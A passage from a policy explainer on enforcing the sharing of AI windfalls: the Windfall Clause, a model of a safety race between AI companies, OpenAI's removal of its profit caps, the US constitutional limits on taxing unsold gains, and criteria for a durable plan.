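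O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company owing large sums under the Clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges. The example company's sales equal roughly three-quarters of US federal revenue. The company would still need courts to protect its patents, contracts and data centres, so openly defying them would hurt its business. It is more likely to delay, as the long transfer-pricing disputes suggest. O'Keefe and colleagues would choose courts with a wide reach, and would give the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that could help the company in court.

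### Whether rivals would sign and stay

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled when companies would make such a promise and keep it. In their model, companies race to build transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. The winner's level of care is its chance of avoiding a disaster that leaves every company with nothing. That chance equals the winner's lead over the next company divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity measures how much a company minds losing to a rival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

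If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40%. If both companies have promised to give away half the prize, and value each dollar given away at 80 cents, winning is worth less to them and losing is less bad. They therefore take more care, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 72%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 of the prize, even though it gives half away.

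To persuade companies to sign, Bova and colleagues would make the promise take effect only if every rival signs. A company would then give up nothing by signing alone, but a single refusal would keep the promise from taking effect for anyone.

Once the companies know who is ahead, the leader usually still prefers the promise to having none, though a leader far enough ahead to be safe anyway would rather have none. Even a leader that prefers the promise might want to weaken it. If both companies in the example had pledged the whole prize, the leader's payoff would be 0.80. Cutting the pledge to 65% would keep the race just as safe and raise the payoff to 0.87. Bova and colleagues do not model that renegotiation.

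The model also assumes that the winner pays. Once a company has won the race without a disaster, its promise can no longer make the race safer, and paying is only a cost.

### OpenAI's profit caps

The closest real case is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples. But by 2023 it had changed the rules so that the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would pass 600 times after ten years.

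In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the price rises far enough. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed far more capital. SoftBank, its largest new investor, could halve its $40 billion commitment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

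OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

Whether the foundation gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take $2 trillion in total, an invented figure.

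| Value of the company, $ trillion | Nonprofit's part under the caps, $ trillion | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 5.2 |

The shares are worth more than the caps if OpenAI does only moderately well. If it becomes as valuable as the example company, the foundation gets 29% of what the caps promised, so the plan fails as a way of sharing a windfall. Future share sales will further reduce the foundation's percentage stake, though its right to extra shares could make up for some of this.

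OpenAI's foundation is already very rich. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially in June to list on the stock market, which would make the foundation's shares easier to sell.

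Critics are more concerned about who runs the foundation. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits have raised concerns about its independence and accountability. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets, although it had held most of those assets for only two months. Giving has since sped up. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, the foundation has approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million.

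A private foundation of that size would have to spend about $8 billion a year. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, which has no such minimum.

The nonprofit held the right to the excess profit, and its own directors agreed to give up that right, so the change from caps to shares didn't need a court ruling that the old promise was void. The two attorneys general had the power to object and used it to bargain over the terms.

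### Taxes the Supreme Court might strike down

Congress can tax a company without its consent, but the Supreme Court can strike the tax down. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. A state with 5% of the people would have to supply 5% of the revenue, even if it had only 1% of the income. In 1895 the Court struck down the federal income tax for breaking this rule. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, lifted the rule for taxes on "incomes". A wealth tax may not count as a tax on income, and it is still disputed whether a tax on unsold gains does.

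*Moore v. United States* (2024) left open whether Congress may tax a rise in the value of an asset before it is sold. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian company that had never paid them a dividend. A 2017 law charged them $14,729 on their share of its past profits. The Supreme Court upheld the tax 7–2 because the company had earned the income and Congress could treat it as belonging to the shareholders. But the majority limited its ruling to income on which the company itself had not been taxed. By ITEP's count, four justices indicated that they might strike down a tax on gains on unsold assets, one vote short of a majority.

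Under *Moore*, Congress could tax at most a small part of the example founder's gain. It could perhaps tax her on her tenth of the $0.6 trillion in book profit that write-offs kept out of her company's taxable profit. At 23.8%, she would owe $14 billion, compared with $119 billion under a yearly tax on the whole gain. If Congress passed the yearly tax and the Court later struck it down, the Treasury would have to refund money that it might already have sent to households.

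#### Relying on the corporate tax

ITEP therefore wants any plan to include a stronger corporate tax. The Court upheld the corporate tax in 1911 as a charge for the privilege of doing business as a corporation, and has never limited that tax as it has limited taxes on individuals. ITEP also considers a tax on gains at death fairly safe, because courts have long let Congress tax transfers of wealth. It supports Kimberly Clausing's proposal for corporate rates that climb to 35% on profit above $10 billion. Under those rates, the example company would owe $279 billion on its taxable profit instead of $168 billion.

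The corporate tax may be safe in court, but Congress and the Treasury have weakened it repeatedly. The first Trump administration made an exception for foreign banks that could cost $50 billion over ten years, according to ITEP. The second has proposed rules that would shrink the 15% minimum tax for cryptocurrency, energy and private equity firms. The corporate tax also covers only profit, while the example company's shareholders gained more than three times its book profit. O'Keefe and colleagues add that many shareholders are not wealthy and that workers seem to bear some of the cost. The objection about workers matters less for a tax on rent, which gives a company little reason to cut investment or wages.

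A company that pays too much tax can sue, but when a company pays too little, courts may find that nobody has suffered the direct loss needed for standing to sue. ITEP's remedy is for Congress to promise the states a fixed percentage of corporate tax revenue, so that they lose money when Treasury undercharges. If the percentage were 10 and an unlawful Treasury rule cut the example company's bill by $20 billion, the states would lose $2 billion and could ask a court to block the rule.

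### Repeal, weak enforcement and retaliation

A tax that is collected late gives its opponents more time to repeal it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that Congress repeals a tax on gains at death. If the founder lives another fifty years, the chance that the tax still exists when she dies is about 8%, so the expected revenue from her $476 billion bill is $37 billion. A yearly tax would have collected much of the money before any repeal.

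A company can also use its windfall to lobby against the levy. If the example company spent an amount equal to 1% of its $550 billion levy on opposing it, that would be $5.5 billion, more than the roughly $4.4 billion spent on all reported federal lobbying in 2024. O'Keefe and colleagues give this lobbying power as a reason to obtain a promise before the windfall exists, though a rich company can also challenge the promise.

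Congress can leave a tax on the books but cut the budget for collecting it. In 2022 it gave the IRS extra enforcement money for ten years, which official forecasters expected to raise over $100 billion more than it cost. Republicans in Congress began cutting the money before President Biden left office, and ITEP says it is now essentially gone. A windfall levy law could set aside a fixed fraction of the revenue for the small team the levy needs, so the team's funding wouldn't depend on a yearly vote.

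Other countries face pressure from Washington over how they tax American companies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure to raise US taxes on people and companies from countries whose taxes it considered unfair, by five percentage points a year up to a maximum of 20. The threat led the other G7 countries to agree to exempt American groups from parts of the global minimum tax, and in June the Treasury asked Congress to drop the measure before it became law.

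ITEP thinks a future US government could easily end that exemption, because no other country wanted it. But the global minimum tax protects against a later American tax cut only if other governments are willing to collect the difference, and in 2025 they gave way.

### Checking whether a plan will last

Anyone judging a plan should first ask who has the right to enforce it. A good enforcer loses money when the company underpays, can afford a long lawsuit and does not owe its position to the company. A state entitled to a fixed percentage of the revenue would qualify. So would an independent distributor whose legal costs the company has to cover, but a foundation that shares its directors with the company would not.

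It also matters who can change the duty, and whether they would gain by weakening it. A contract could require an outside body to approve any amendment. An ordinary law lasts only as long as a majority in Congress supports it, but a payment that has already become someone's property is better protected. If citizens own shares outright, a government that takes them must normally pay fair value.

The duty to pay should become binding before anyone knows which company will earn the windfall, and small payments should start soon afterward. Until people receive the first payment, the plan's opponents know what it will cost them, but nobody would notice losing the money.

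Finally, the collector needs evidence that does not come from the payer. Stock exchanges publish share prices, customers hold invoices and utilities read electricity meters. Profit forecasts, prices between subsidiaries and counts of tokens used in-house all come from the company. A plan that relies on them should give the collector a right to inspect the records from the start. It should also set a standard charge that applies when records are missing, high enough that the company gains nothing by hiding them.
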